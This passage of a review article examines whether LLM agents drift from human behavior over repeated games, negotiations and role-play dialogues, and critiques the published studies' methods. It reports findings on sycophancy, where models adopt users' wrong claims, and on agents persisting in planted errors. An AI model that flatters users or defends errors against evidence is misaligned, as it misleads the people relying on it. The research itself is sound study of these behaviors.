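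Barkett and colleagues did find escalation when two copies of the model discussed the decision. They report a rate of 46.2% when one copy had the final say and 99.2% when the two decided as equals. But the published figures are inconsistent. They also give the same two percentages as the average share of the money that went to the consumer products division, with an average of 48.7% for both groups together. The groups were almost the same size, so the combined average should be about 73%.

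In another experiment, the model played a finance executive under personal pressure. The executive had championed a declining division for more than twenty years, was going through a divorce, had a child's college tuition to pay and held stock options tied to the division. In this role, the model gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget.

Barkett and colleagues conclude that escalation depends on the social and organizational setting, but their last experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The model had made no earlier decision, so it had no answer of its own to be loyal to. It was playing a character whom many readers would expect to escalate, and whose stock options gave him a selfish reason to do so. The experiment also lacked a comparison run with the same financial results but without the personal story. The result suggests caution about giving agents elaborate backstories,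 but it provides little evidence about loyalty to earlier answers.

In the investment experiment where the model made the first decision itself, it readily abandoned that decision. One possible reason is that the financial results gave it strong new evidence, whereas a model guessing the latitude of a little-known city has almost nothing to go on besides its earlier answer. Reasoning before answering is probably not the whole explanation, because o1-preview also reasons and still favored its visible answers. The experiment tested only o4-mini, so the difference could also be peculiar to that model.

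### Loyalty or ordinary updating?

A simpler explanation is that models give weight to any claim in their context, including their own earlier answers. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) make this argument about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong, in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They consider it a failure of the useful ability to revise an answer in light of new information.

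Four recent models, two from the GPT-5.6 family and two from Claude 5, received factual questions along with a claim that a wrong option was correct. The claim came from the user, an unnamed third party, an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool. All of these sources could change the models' answers, and credible ones did so far more often than the user. Models also changed their answers more often when the source's stated accuracy was higher. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's option.

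To check whether the models were trying to please the user, Shapira and colleagues told them in some runs that only a private grader would see the answer. The user's claim influenced the answers about as much as in the other runs. The researchers also used a separate task, with points at stake, to check that the models could use information about who would see their answers.

They then looked inside two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, for weights that support sycophancy. For each weight $w$, they estimated how removing it would change the loss $\ell$, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce a given sycophantic answer:

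$$\Delta \ell \approx -w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

The researchers excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights, out of billions, to zero. The models became less sycophantic but also less willing to accept claims from credible sources, including correct ones that would have fixed a mistake. Their general abilities stayed largely intact. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original search with new examples. Sycophancy and acceptance of credible claims therefore depend partly on the same weights.

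This is good evidence about deference to users, but it is unclear whether it extends to a model's own answers, because Shapira and colleagues did not include the model's earlier answer among the sources they compared. The updating account is consistent with the results on authorship if models treat themselves as more reliable than users or other AIs. A model would then treat "your previous answer" like "an expert's answer", and Gemma would have ignored the other model's answer because its accuracy was unknown.

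A test that could decide between the accounts would hold reliability constant. The prompt would present the same earlier answer in the same place, credit it to the model, the user or another AI, and state in each case that the source is right 70% of the time on such questions. If models are only treating the earlier answer as evidence, they should give it equal weight whoever it is credited to, and no weight when the stated accuracy is no better than guessing. If they give it more weight when it is credited to them, the difference would measure their loyalty to their own answers.

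As a second test, researchers could remove the 1,000 weights and measure how much a visible first answer raises confidence when there is no advice. A smaller boost would suggest that the model's own answers act through the same mechanism as other people's claims, while an unchanged boost would point to a separate one. The test has to leave out advice because a model that has become less responsive to criticism will keep its answers more often, whatever the cause.

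### An early error, defended later

Loyalty matters most for drift when the first answer is wrong. Gemma could do the even-number task perfectly, but it kept about a quarter of the wrong answers that researchers had planted, averaged over all types of advice. Wang and Koch challenged their models with an argument for the position each model had originally preferred. After the challenge, seven of the models still favored the planted position in 26% to 47% of the responses that had adopted it, and Qwen-2.5 did so in 86%.

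They interpret this as models defending a position because they had committed to it. But the challenge came in a separate prompt that repeated the planted sentence, so the sentence itself may have kept influencing the model. For GPT-4o, the results at this stage were also almost the same whether the sentence had named the model, the user or another AI.

Both experiments stop after one challenge, so they don't show how long an error would last. If a model had an independent 25% chance of keeping its error at each challenge, fewer than 2% of errors would survive three challenges. If it always kept the same quarter of its errors, those errors would last indefinitely.

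An error that lasts can make an agent's behavior either rigid or unstable. Suppose the phone seller wrongly estimates in round 2 that its phones are worth 70 dollars, when buyers would pay 80. If it sticks to that estimate, it may sell at 70 in every round. A comparison with its own first turns would show no drift, but its prices would fall further below those of human sellers if demand rose and they raised theirs.

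The same estimate can also cause a visible change in behavior. When a buyer offers 80, the agent could explain the high offer by assuming that the buyer expects a free case, and include one. After the next high offer, it adds a charger. By round 40, it is giving away accessories that nobody asked for. This looks like gradual drift, but the agent's estimate of what a phone is worth has not changed since round 2. If the estimate were corrected in the history and the later rounds replayed, both the low price and the free accessories should disappear, which would show that the estimate caused both.

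## Repeated games played by people and by models

Researchers can tell whether a steady phone-selling agent is falling behind human sellers only if they know how people behave in rounds 2, 10 and 40 of the same task. Repeated games are a good source of such data, and the best known is the prisoner's dilemma.

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In one version of this game, both earn 7 points if both cooperate. If only one defects, the defector earns 10 points and the cooperator earns nothing. If both defect, neither earns anything. Defecting never earns less than cooperating and sometimes earns more, so a player who thinks only of the current round will defect. Two such players end up with nothing when they could have had 7 points each. When the same two players play repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did before.

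In a repeated game, the payoffs stay the same in every round, so higher stakes or poorer buyers can't explain a change in behavior. Each move is a single choice or number, so researchers don't have to interpret what people say, as they do with bargaining and dispute dialogues. Economists have run these games with people for decades, and some have published the choices from every round. But the other players' behavior varies, so an agent that defects more in round 40 than in round 1 may be responding to partners who are also defecting more.

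### Human averages from different individuals

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) replaced the people in a large prisoner's dilemma experiment with language models. Each player had a position in a network and chose one action per round, which applied to all of its neighbors. One network was a regular lattice of 625 players with four neighbors each, and the other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbors each. In control versions of the experiment, the connections changed at random every round.

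The researchers first ran nine open-weight models on the lattice. The models cooperated at very different rates, and Llama 4 came closest to the human data, so the researchers used it for the main comparisons. As in the human experiment, cooperation among the Llama agents fell in the early rounds and then leveled off, and it was about equally common in the two fixed networks. In a typical round, the share of cooperators differed from the human share by 8 to 11 percentage points. The agents matched the overall trend in human cooperation better than its round-to-round changes.

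The individual agents were less like people. The table shows the average share of rounds in which a player cooperated and, in brackets, the standard deviation across players, which measures how much they differed.

| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 0.368 (0.170) | 0.291 (0.069) |
| Varied number of neighbors | 0.405 (0.158) | 0.314 (0.148) |
| Lattice, connections changing | 0.292 (0.209) | 0.238 (0.047) |
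| Varied number, connections changing | 0.322 (0.209) | 0.361 (0.089) |

Chance alone could produce most of the variation among the agents on the lattice. If identical players cooperated at random 29% of the time for 50 rounds, their cooperation rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.064. People varied far more, so some must have been consistently more cooperative than others. The agents varied almost as much as people only in the fixed network where players had different numbers of neighbors, perhaps because those agents faced different situations.

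The agents also followed different rules from people. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues calculated how likely a player was to cooperate, given its own last move and the share of its neighbors who had just cooperated. On the lattice, the agents' probability of cooperating after a cooperative move differed from people's by about 40 percentage points. After a defection, the difference was about 24 points, and the agents' probability of cooperating changed with their neighbors' cooperation in the opposite direction from people's. Replacing 20% of the agents with players that chose at random reduced the difference after a cooperative move to about 26 points, but the rules still did not match.

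The averages match partly because the researchers picked the best of nine models on the lattice. The other networks are a fairer test, and the average error on them was about the same.

A growing history also can't explain the decline in cooperation, because after the first round each prompt contained only the round number and the choices and payoffs from the previous round. An agent in round 40 read about as much text as one in round 2, and it could not see its mistakes or commitments from before the previous round.

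A group's cooperation can fall even if every member follows the same rule throughout. As an illustration, with invented numbers, let $x_t$ be the share of players who cooperate in round $t$, and suppose that each player responds to its neighbors in such a way that

$$x_{t+1} = 0.1 + 0.6\,x_t$$

If 60% of players cooperate in the first round, the share falls to 46%, then 38%, then 33%, and settles at 25%, even though no player has become more selfish. The prompts may also have contributed to the fall, since the published template explains the payoffs only in the first round.

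### Does the gap grow?

Older comparisons of models and people rarely answer this question because they tend to report averages. In 2024, Mei and colleagues compared GPT models with a database of 88,595 people in several games, including the trust game, in which one player sends money that is multiplied before it reaches the other, who decides how much to return. They found the models' average play "statistically indistinguishable from a random human", but an average can't show whether the similarity lasts from round to round.

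In a 2026 review, Teo collected 15 studies of strategic games. The direction of the differences between models and people was fairly consistent. Models usually divided money more equally than people, cooperated more, or played closer to the theoretical solution. But Teo could rarely extract the size of the difference, and so could not combine the studies into an overall estimate. Teo relied on published abstracts, so the full papers may contain the missing figures. The review's table lists two of the 15 studies as having no human participants.

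The experiments that follow players over time give different answers, depending on the game and the model.

| Game and model | People over the rounds | Model over the rounds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, Qwen 2.5 | Give less | Gives the same or slightly more | Grows |
| Public goods with sanctions, o1-mini | End near the maximum | Falls to zero | Grows |
| Rock-paper-scissors, GPT OSS 120B | Win more often | Wins less often | Grows |
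| Repeated gambles, most models | Improve early in some tasks | Barely change | Mostly constant, sometimes opens early |
| Prisoner's dilemma, small Qwen model | Cooperate about half the time or less | Always cooperates | Roughly constant |
| Network dilemma, Llama 4 | Cooperate less, then level off | Same pattern | Little or none in the trend |
| Rock-paper-scissors, Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 | Win more often | Improve sooner | Opens early, then closes |
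| Sealed-bid auctions, GPT-4o | No data for each round | No trend | Unknown |

### Gaps that grow

In the public goods game, the gap grows because people's contributions fall while those of the Qwen 2.5 models do not. Teo tried 360 combinations of settings, including model size, wording and temperature, which controls how random a model's outputs are. Contributions declined in only a few combinations, all of which used a 3-billion-parameter model and a competitive description of the game. The steepest decline was 0.63 tokens a round, compared with 0.91 for people.

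The largest instruction-tuned model gave 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when the game had no fixed end than when it had a known last round. But telling the model that it had reached the last round had an effect at only one temperature. People typically give less in the last round because nobody can respond to their choice afterwards.

Rewards and punishments change what people do. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, an agent first chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. In the sanctioning group, a member could spend a token to give another member one token or take three away. They based this design on a human experiment in which people moved to the sanctioning group and ended up contributing close to the maximum.

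The models showed four patterns. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B became more cooperative or stayed highly cooperative, as people did. The thinking model o1-mini contributed less and less until it gave nothing. Two versions of o3-mini that reasoned less before answering barely changed, often contributing about 10 tokens whatever happened. The o1-preview model and the o3-mini version that reasoned most swung between cooperating and defecting, but the researchers could afford only one run of each.

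A rising line is therefore close to human behavior in this game but far from it in Teo's. The gap between models and people in each round is unknown because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had only averages or final-round figures for people. They also found that, to support cooperation, people punished 1.66 times for every reward, while no model punished more often than it rewarded.

Whether o1-mini drifted is debatable. Its written reasoning included the statement that contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff when the group had no sanctions. The prompts did not tell agents to pursue the group's interest, so contributing less could be a sensible response to the incentives. The decline in contributions counts as drift only if the agent's job was to cooperate or to stand in for a human player.

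*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* reports a clearer case of deterioration in rock-paper-scissors. Four models played 300-round games against 15 simple programs, and their play was compared with that of 411 people who had faced the same programs. Some programs followed a fixed pattern 90% of the time, such as playing the move that would have beaten the other player's previous move. A player who noticed the pattern could win most rounds.

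GPT OSS 120B's win rate against these opponents fell as the game went on. The payoffs and the opponents' rules stayed the same, and the model had more evidence about the pattern in round 300 than in round 30. The researchers suggest that the model could not make good use of a long history. This result fits the definition of drift better than any other in these games, but the experiment doesn't show whether the length of the history or its content caused the decline, because the model's own losing moves accumulated in the history as it grew.

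### Gaps that stay constant or close

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 improved in the same rock-paper-scissors games. They reached a nearly optimal win rate sooner than people did, but people ended at a similar level. An average over the whole game would therefore show the models ahead, while the last 50 rounds alone would show almost no difference.

The researchers then looked for rules that could explain the moves, using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a computer program to improve its score. The score rewarded short programs that could predict a player's next move. The program that best balanced brevity and accuracy for people counted how often the opponent had played each move. The one for Gemini 2.5 Pro counted how often each move had come after each of the others, so it could pick up patterns that the program for people would miss.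 These programs predict behavior well, but the people and the models may not have reasoned that way.

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) also found that people and models made similar choices on average but followed different rules. In the study, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people chose between two options 100 times. They did not know the odds, but after each choice they saw the results of both options. In one task, the first option always gave 0 points, while the second gave 1 point 90% of the time and took away 10 points otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1 points per choice. People chose the second option 71% of the time, and the models chose it 74% to 90% of the time.

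To find out how the players decided, Horowitz and Plonsky compared their choices with simple strategies. Always picking the option that had just given more points would have matched the models' choices 78% to 91% of the time, but people's choices only 67% of the time. After losing 10 points on the gamble, the models avoided it in the next round and then mostly went back to it. People were most willing to gamble three rounds after the loss and then gradually became more cautious. They may have been looking for a pattern in the losses, although there was none.

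In most tasks, neither people nor models changed much between the first 20 rounds and the last 20. The models' reliance on the latest outcome therefore looks like a constant difference from people. It might limit some kinds of drift, because an agent that ignores outcomes from fifty rounds ago is unlikely to be misled by them. The exceptions were two tasks in which the options' payoffs were linked. In these, a gap opened early because people learned the better option mostly in the early rounds, while most of the models barely improved.

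*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) gives a simpler example of a constant gap between people and models. People in the comparison data cooperated in 56.1% of 100 rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round in both cases. Most of the other small models also cooperated more than people did, but Phi cooperated only 28% of the time with a fixed partner.

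The auction results are harder to classify. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, GPT-4o's bids also showed no trend over 15 rounds in which the winner paid the second-highest bid. The average deviation from the best bid was 0.128 in the first five rounds and 0.145 in the last five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The prompt included a record of previous rounds and an instruction to learn from it.

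The gap between GPT-4o's bids and people's bids may have changed over the game, even though GPT-4o's bids were steady. The researchers reconstructed the human bids from published summary statistics, which do not describe each round. Some of those statistics also exclude the first few rounds, when people are still learning. If people were improving in those rounds, the gap was changing.

### How the history format affects the result

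These experiments gave the models different amounts of history. The Llama 4 agents saw one previous round, the agents in the sanctions game saw five, and the agents in the gambling tasks could see every previous round. An experiment with a short window can show how agents respond to recent events, but it prevents some causes of drift from operating. An agent that sees only five rounds can't directly copy a mistake from ten rounds ago, although the mistake might still affect it through its later moves or the other players' reactions.

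The layout of the history can affect an agent's choices even when the content is the same. Horowitz and Plonsky gave some agents the past rounds as an ordinary chat and others a list of all past choices and payoffs in each new prompt. In a task where one option never paid less than the other, Gemini chose the better option 96% of the time with the list and 67% of the time with the chat. GPT-4o mini's rates were 77% and 59%.

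The list did not always help. In the task with a rare large win, GPT-4o mini chose the better option 33% of the time with the list and 49% with the chat. Its strategy also seemed to depend on the format. Its choices with the list most often matched the rule of picking whichever option had just paid more, while its choices with the chat more often matched "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats a choice after a gain and switches otherwise, even if the other option would have done worse. Horowitz and Plonsky describe the format's overall effect on learning as inconsistent and not large, but the format could still change how the same model compares with people.

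### Opponents and the end of the game

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested people and six models in rock-paper-scissors against two programs with fixed rules. One program repeated its move after a win and switched to its opponent's last move after a loss. The other repeated its move after a loss and switched to its opponent's last move after a win. Both were predictable, but the results differed sharply. The table shows how many more rounds, on average, the players won than the program did.

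| Program's rule | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat after a win, move up after a loss | +2.01 | +4.50 |
| Move down after a win, repeat after a loss | +6.42 | −6.44 |

Models seemed to adapt better than people against the first program but worse against the second, so testing with only one program would have given a misleading comparison. Results against the second program also varied by model. DeepSeek-R1 won about 20 fewer rounds than its opponent, while Claude 3.7 won slightly more.

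As in Teo's public goods game, the results are limited because the agents played against copies of themselves. The Qwen agents in Gao and Raffo's experiment never faced a defection, so their steady 100% cooperation rate is weak evidence that they would cooperate as consistently with a human partner who sometimes defects.

The human baseline also depends on the setup. In the data that Zheng and colleagues used, people cooperated 37.6% of the time when each round had a 75% chance of leading to another, but only 21.4% of the time when they knew the game would last four rounds, the average length of the uncertain game. If an agent believes the game is open-ended while the people it is compared with know when it ends, part of the difference in cooperation will come from the instructions.

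### How the choice of model affects the result

Among the nine models that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested, even modified versions of the same Llama models followed different cooperation curves. In the auctions where winners paid their own bids, people's bids deviated from the theoretical optimum by about 25% on average. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* reports deviations of almost 28% for GPT-4o, 38% for the small Llama 3 8B and less than 0.1% for the thinking model GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini therefore has little room to improve, so a flat line from it would mean something different from GPT-4o's flat line.

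The model whose average cooperation rate is closest to people's can still change in the opposite direction over a game, so the average alone is not enough to choose a model. Suppose people's cooperation falls steadily from 60% to 20% while a model's rises steadily from 20% to 60%. Both average 40%, but their rates match only in the middle of the game.

Results also become outdated quickly. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* discusses an earlier study of ten-round rock-paper-scissors, in which GPT-3.5 played no better than chance and GPT-4 did worse than people. Within a few years, the stronger models in the later experiment were learning their opponents' patterns faster than people did, while GPT OSS 120B got worse during the game.

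## Negotiations and role-play compared with people turn by turn

Unlike players in a repeated game, negotiators mostly talk, so researchers following a negotiation turn by turn have to rate the replies, track the offers or classify what each speaker is trying to do. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) compared ratings of a model's replies and human-written ones at 23 points in the same negotiation, and found the clearest example of a gap between a model and people that widens during a conversation.

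The negotiation came from a company that makes communication training software. The trainee plays a customer who is extending a software contract, and the program plays the supplier, using replies people wrote in advance. Lu and colleagues followed the path through this script that leads to the best outcome and had a model write an alternative to each of the supplier's replies. The model was Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on 90 conversation scenarios.

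Thirty-eight people chose the better-fitting reply at each turn and later rated both replies on six qualities. Each person judged only turns 1 to 12 or only turns 13 to 23, to avoid fatigue. The two kinds of reply started out level in overall quality, rated from 1 to 5, but the gap between them grew by 0.029 points per turn (p = 0.001). The gap also grew for the other five qualities, which included naturalness and fit with the conversation.

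### What the interaction term means

The figure of 0.029 comes from a regression of this form:

$$\text{rating} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 M + \beta_2 t + \beta_3 (M \times t)$$

Here $t$ is the turn number, and $M$ is 1 for the model's replies and 0 for the scripted ones. The last term is zero for scripted replies, so their ratings change by $\beta_2$ per turn, while ratings of the model's replies change by $\beta_2 + \beta_3$. The interaction coefficient $\beta_3$ is therefore the amount by which the gap between the two changes each turn.

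For overall quality, $\beta_2$ was 0.027 and $\beta_3$ was −0.029, so the ratings of the scripted replies rose by 0.027 points per turn, while the model's fell by only 0.002. Between turns 1 and 23, the scripted replies gained about 0.59 points and the model's lost about 0.04. The gap at the end was about two-thirds of a point, almost all of it from the improvement in the scripted replies.

Lu and colleagues describe the result as a significant degradation of the model's replies, but a significant interaction shows only that the two slopes differ. The model's decline of 0.002 per turn is too small to distinguish from no change. That figure assumes that the scripted replies are the reference condition, which they state only for their second experiment, but other common codings would give the model a slope at least as high.

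The second experiment found a difference in the same direction, but it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.067). Gemini 2.0 Flash rated replies in three more scenarios of over 30 turns each, after seeing examples of the human ratings. Its ratings of the scripted replies rose by 0.019 points per turn, while its ratings of the model's replies rose by only about 0.002 (interaction = −0.017).

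The model barely changed from its first turns, but it fell behind as the human baseline rose. In Teo's public goods game, the agents also stayed steady while the people changed.

Most raters preferred the scripted reply to the model's at 20 of the 23 turns, and their preference did not change significantly as the conversation went on (p = 0.504). This is compatible with a widening gap in the ratings, because a choice shows which reply a rater preferred but not by how much. The share preferring the model's reply also varied from 5% to 68% across turns, so a modest trend would have been hard to detect.

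### Whose replies did the model read?

Self-conditioning can explain the widening gap only if the model's own earlier replies were in its context. The prompt contained the previous statements, the customer's last line and the customer's next line. Lu and colleagues do not say whether the supplier's lines among the previous statements came from the script or from the model. If they came from the script, the model's own mistakes were never in its context, so self-conditioning is ruled out.

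The published replies only weakly suggest that the model was copying itself. It began its replies at turns 13 and 14 with "I'll see what I can do" and used the phrase again at turn 19, before it first appeared in the script at turn 21. But a model with a small stock of phrases would repeat them regardless of what it had read.

The gap may also have grown because the later turns were harder. The conversation began with greetings, where almost any polite reply fits, and moved on to specific offers. At turn 20, the model offered a "14% discount" when the two sides were discussing a 14% price increase.

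The script had an advantage here because the customer's lines were written to follow it. At turn 12, the scripted supplier offers a free consultant for two weeks, and the customer thanks the supplier for the suggestion. The model instead wrote "We can't give discounts", which makes the customer's thanks sound odd. Only 5% of raters preferred the model's reply.

To separate these causes, researchers could have the model write the reply at turn 20 after the scripted history and again after its own. They could also cut the small talk so that the same difficult question comes at turn 10. Even then, the human baseline would be a polished script by writers who knew how the conversation would end, a higher standard than a person negotiating live.

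### The shape of concessions

Offers are easier to compare than the quality of replies, but they are expected to change during bargaining. A seller who starts at 90 dollars and comes down to 70 hasn't drifted. Agents are therefore compared with people on when and how quickly they lower the price.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, describe each negotiator's offers with an S-shaped curve:

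$$y(x) = d + b \tanh(ax - c)$$

The function $\tanh$ rises from −1 to 1, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The offer in round $x$ is $y(x)$, $d$ is the middle of the curve, and $b$ is half the distance between its two ends. The size of $a$ determines how abruptly the offers change, and its sign determines whether they go up or down. The offers change fastest at round $c/a$.

From this curve, Shah and colleagues calculate a rigidity index, where $T$ is the number of rounds:

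$$\text{CRI} = 1 - \frac{1.32}{|a|\,T}$$

The quantity $1.32/|a|$ is the number of rounds between the curve's two sharpest bends, and most of the movement happens in those rounds. An index near 1 means the negotiator made most of the concessions in a short burst, and an index near 0 means the negotiator spread them over the whole negotiation.

Two invented sequences for the phone seller show the difference. Both start at 90 dollars and end at 70.

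| Seller | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Size of $a$ | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 90 | 89 | 85 | 75 | 71 | 70 | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| Steady | 90 | 87 | 82 | 78 | 73 | 70 | 0.3 | 0.27 |

Shah and colleagues compared people with four small OpenAI models in a negotiation over a house. The seller could accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations. The table shows the results when the two sides could talk freely.

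| Negotiators | Buyer's index | Seller's index | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.64 | 0.72 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.39 | 0.61 | $228,500 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.22 | 0.74 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | 0.11 | 0.56 | $226,300 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.01 | 0.58 | $225,000 |

People usually settled in the middle, while two of the models typically settled at the seller's minimum. The model sellers' concessions were about as bunched together as people's, but the model buyers' were much less so.

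A low index is hard to interpret, however, because the formula leaves out $b$, the size of the concessions. A buyer who stays close to $225,000 throughout can get the same score as one who steadily raises the offer. Shah and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 mini's buyer was too compliant, yet it typically paid the lowest price the seller could accept. Elsewhere, they describe the index as the share of turns in which a negotiator refuses to move, which is a different quantity. The negotiations also averaged only five or six rounds, which is very little data for fitting four parameters.

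The index also reduces a whole negotiation to one number, so it can't show whether the gap between models and people grew from round to round. Much of the gap may be there from the start. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025), two copies of the same model bargained over a price, and the first offer correlated closely with the final price (0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro). The experiment had no human players, so it doesn't show whether models depend on the first offer more than people do.

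### Anger and strategy in disputes

Disputes add emotion to the bargaining. In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) used 248 conversations in which pairs of people played a buyer and a seller quarreling over a sports jersey the buyer had bought online for a sick nephew. The pairs argued about a refund, their negative reviews of each other and who should apologize. The researchers then had each of four models play both roles in 250 conversations.

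Kwon and colleagues gave each model agent a personality description, such as "very" talkative or "a bit" anxious, and its own priorities in the dispute. They chose these so that the agents as a group had roughly the same mix of traits as the people. This makes it less likely that the two groups differ simply because the human group contains more agreeable people, but they did not match individual agents to particular people.

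A classifier scored the anger in each message from 0 to 1. In one conversation between two copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score fell from 0.93 in the first message to 0.15 in the sixth, rose to 0.96 in the eighth and ended at 0.10. All four models expressed more anger on average than people, whose mean score was 0.286. GPT-4.1's mean was 0.183 higher than that, and Claude's was 0.367 higher.

Kwon and colleagues used dynamic time warping to compare how anger developed. This method stretches or compresses parts of two curves to align them as closely as possible, then measures the remaining difference. The average distance was 0.86 between two human conversations and 1.05 between a human conversation and one by GPT-4.1. The other three models were further from people.

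Time warping is useful for comparing conversations of different lengths, but it removes differences in timing, which matter most for drift. Suppose a person's anger drops from 0.9 to 0.1 after the second message, and an agent's makes the same drop after the eighth. Their anger levels differ by 0.8 for six messages, but the warped distance between them is zero.

A follow-up by the same team, *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026), classifies messages by strategy, such as stating facts, explaining one's interests, proposing a solution, making a concession, appealing to rules or making threats. People began mostly with facts and moved on to interests, proposals and concessions. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed their mix of strategies less over time and rarely established the facts first. Models generally made proposals from the beginning and conceded earlier than people. Claude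 3.7 Sonnet came closest to the human sequence.

This pattern suggests that the gap in strategy is widest at the start, when people are still establishing the facts, and may narrow once they begin to make proposals. A gradual departure from human behavior would instead widen the gap over time. But the researchers did not test whether the gap changed significantly, and the published curves cover conversations with highly extraverted speakers.

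They also compared stages of a conversation, which can cover very different numbers of turns. In the 2025 experiment, people's disputes lasted 5.5 rounds on average and Gemini's lasted 11.6. Comparing them at round 10 would match typical Gemini conversations with the few human disputes that lasted that long, which were probably the hardest to settle. Comparing by stage avoids this problem but matches a person's third round with an agent's sixth.

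*EMPATH* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared real crisis counseling conversations with ones written by three frontier models. The real set contained 2,478 text conversations between volunteer counselors and Black people who had contacted a crisis line about grief. Distress fell over the course of both kinds of conversation, but negative messages tended to come in longer runs in the simulated ones. After a negative message, the texter's next message was also negative 84.1% of the time in the real conversations and 89.4% of the time in the simulated ones. If those rates stayed constant, an average run of negative messages would last about six messages for real texters and nine for simulated ones.

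Real conversations also differed from one another more than the averages showed. When Gong and colleagues sorted the conversations into five patterns, such as early improvement or unresolved distress, each pattern accounted for about a fifth of the real ones. When two model agents played the texter and the counselor, 64% of conversations ended in unresolved high distress. Part of this difference came from the rule for ending those conversations, not from the agents' behavior. The emotion labels also came from a small language model that sometimes misread African American Language.

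### Equal gains from different trades

Models can do as well as people in a negotiation while behaving quite differently. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people trade colored chips in groups of three. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had private values of between 10 cents and a dollar for the other colors. The researchers then repeated the games with groups of model agents, using the same chips and values.

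In the three-color version, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. Both groups' gains rose fairly steadily over the nine turns, and neither appeared to fall behind.

The proposals people and models made were much less alike. People tended to ask for about as many chips as they offered, while the models often offered more than they requested, sometimes five for one. The models were also more likely to propose trades that would lose them money.

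The total gain doesn't show this difference because it doesn't depend on how the players divide it. Suppose a blue chip is worth 20 cents to Ann and 90 cents to Ben, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to each of them. If Ben buys the blue chip for one green chip, Ann gains 30 cents and Ben gains 40, for a total of 70. If he pays two green chips, Ann gains 80 cents and Ben loses 10, so the total is still 70.

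Giving too much away also hurt GPT-4o agents later in the game, when they often missed a better trade because they had already committed the chips they needed for it. An agent that was equally generous in every turn could therefore do worse in later turns even though its behavior had not drifted. But Qian and colleagues combined the proposals from all nine turns when they measured generosity, so their results don't show whether it stayed constant.

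Models may concede too much even when they understand the other side. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents told about their partner's preferences reasoned about them accurately, but then often gave the partner what it wanted without getting something valuable in return. Requiring them to state a trade before each offer made individual turns look more strategic but did not make the final agreements more efficient.

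Stronger models don't necessarily share this weakness. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 negotiated with business students who were completing a negotiation course. In bargaining over a property's price, GPT-5 captured 60.3% of the available gain on average and the students 39.7%. The students always played the seller, so some of GPT-5's advantage may have come from its role as buyer. In a job negotiation with seven issues, the students captured 53.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-5 had extra help in that negotiation from a program that tracked both sides' interests and planned each round.

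### Which comparisons can show drift

Almost all of these experiments recorded every turn, but many of the published comparisons combine the turns into an average or a single score.

| Study | Compared over the course of the conversation | Compared only as an average or total |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Quality ratings and preferences | None |
| Shah and colleagues | None | Shape of the offers, final price |
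| Kwon and colleagues (2025) | None | Anger level and pattern, mix of strategies |
| *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* | Mix of strategies, by stage | Escalation, final outcome |
| Gong and colleagues | Distress | Chance of staying negative |
| Qian and colleagues | Total gains | Generosity of proposals |
| Zhu and colleagues | None | Division of the gains |

As in the repeated games, an average or total can't show whether a gap grew. GPT-5 might have won its 60% with a strong opening offer and then conceded more easily than a person would, or it might have bargained harder in every round.

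Researchers could often settle this with data they already have. The human jersey disputes are public, and Zhu and colleagues collected transcripts of their negotiations. A regression like the one Lu and colleagues used could estimate how the gap in anger or concession size changes from turn to turn.

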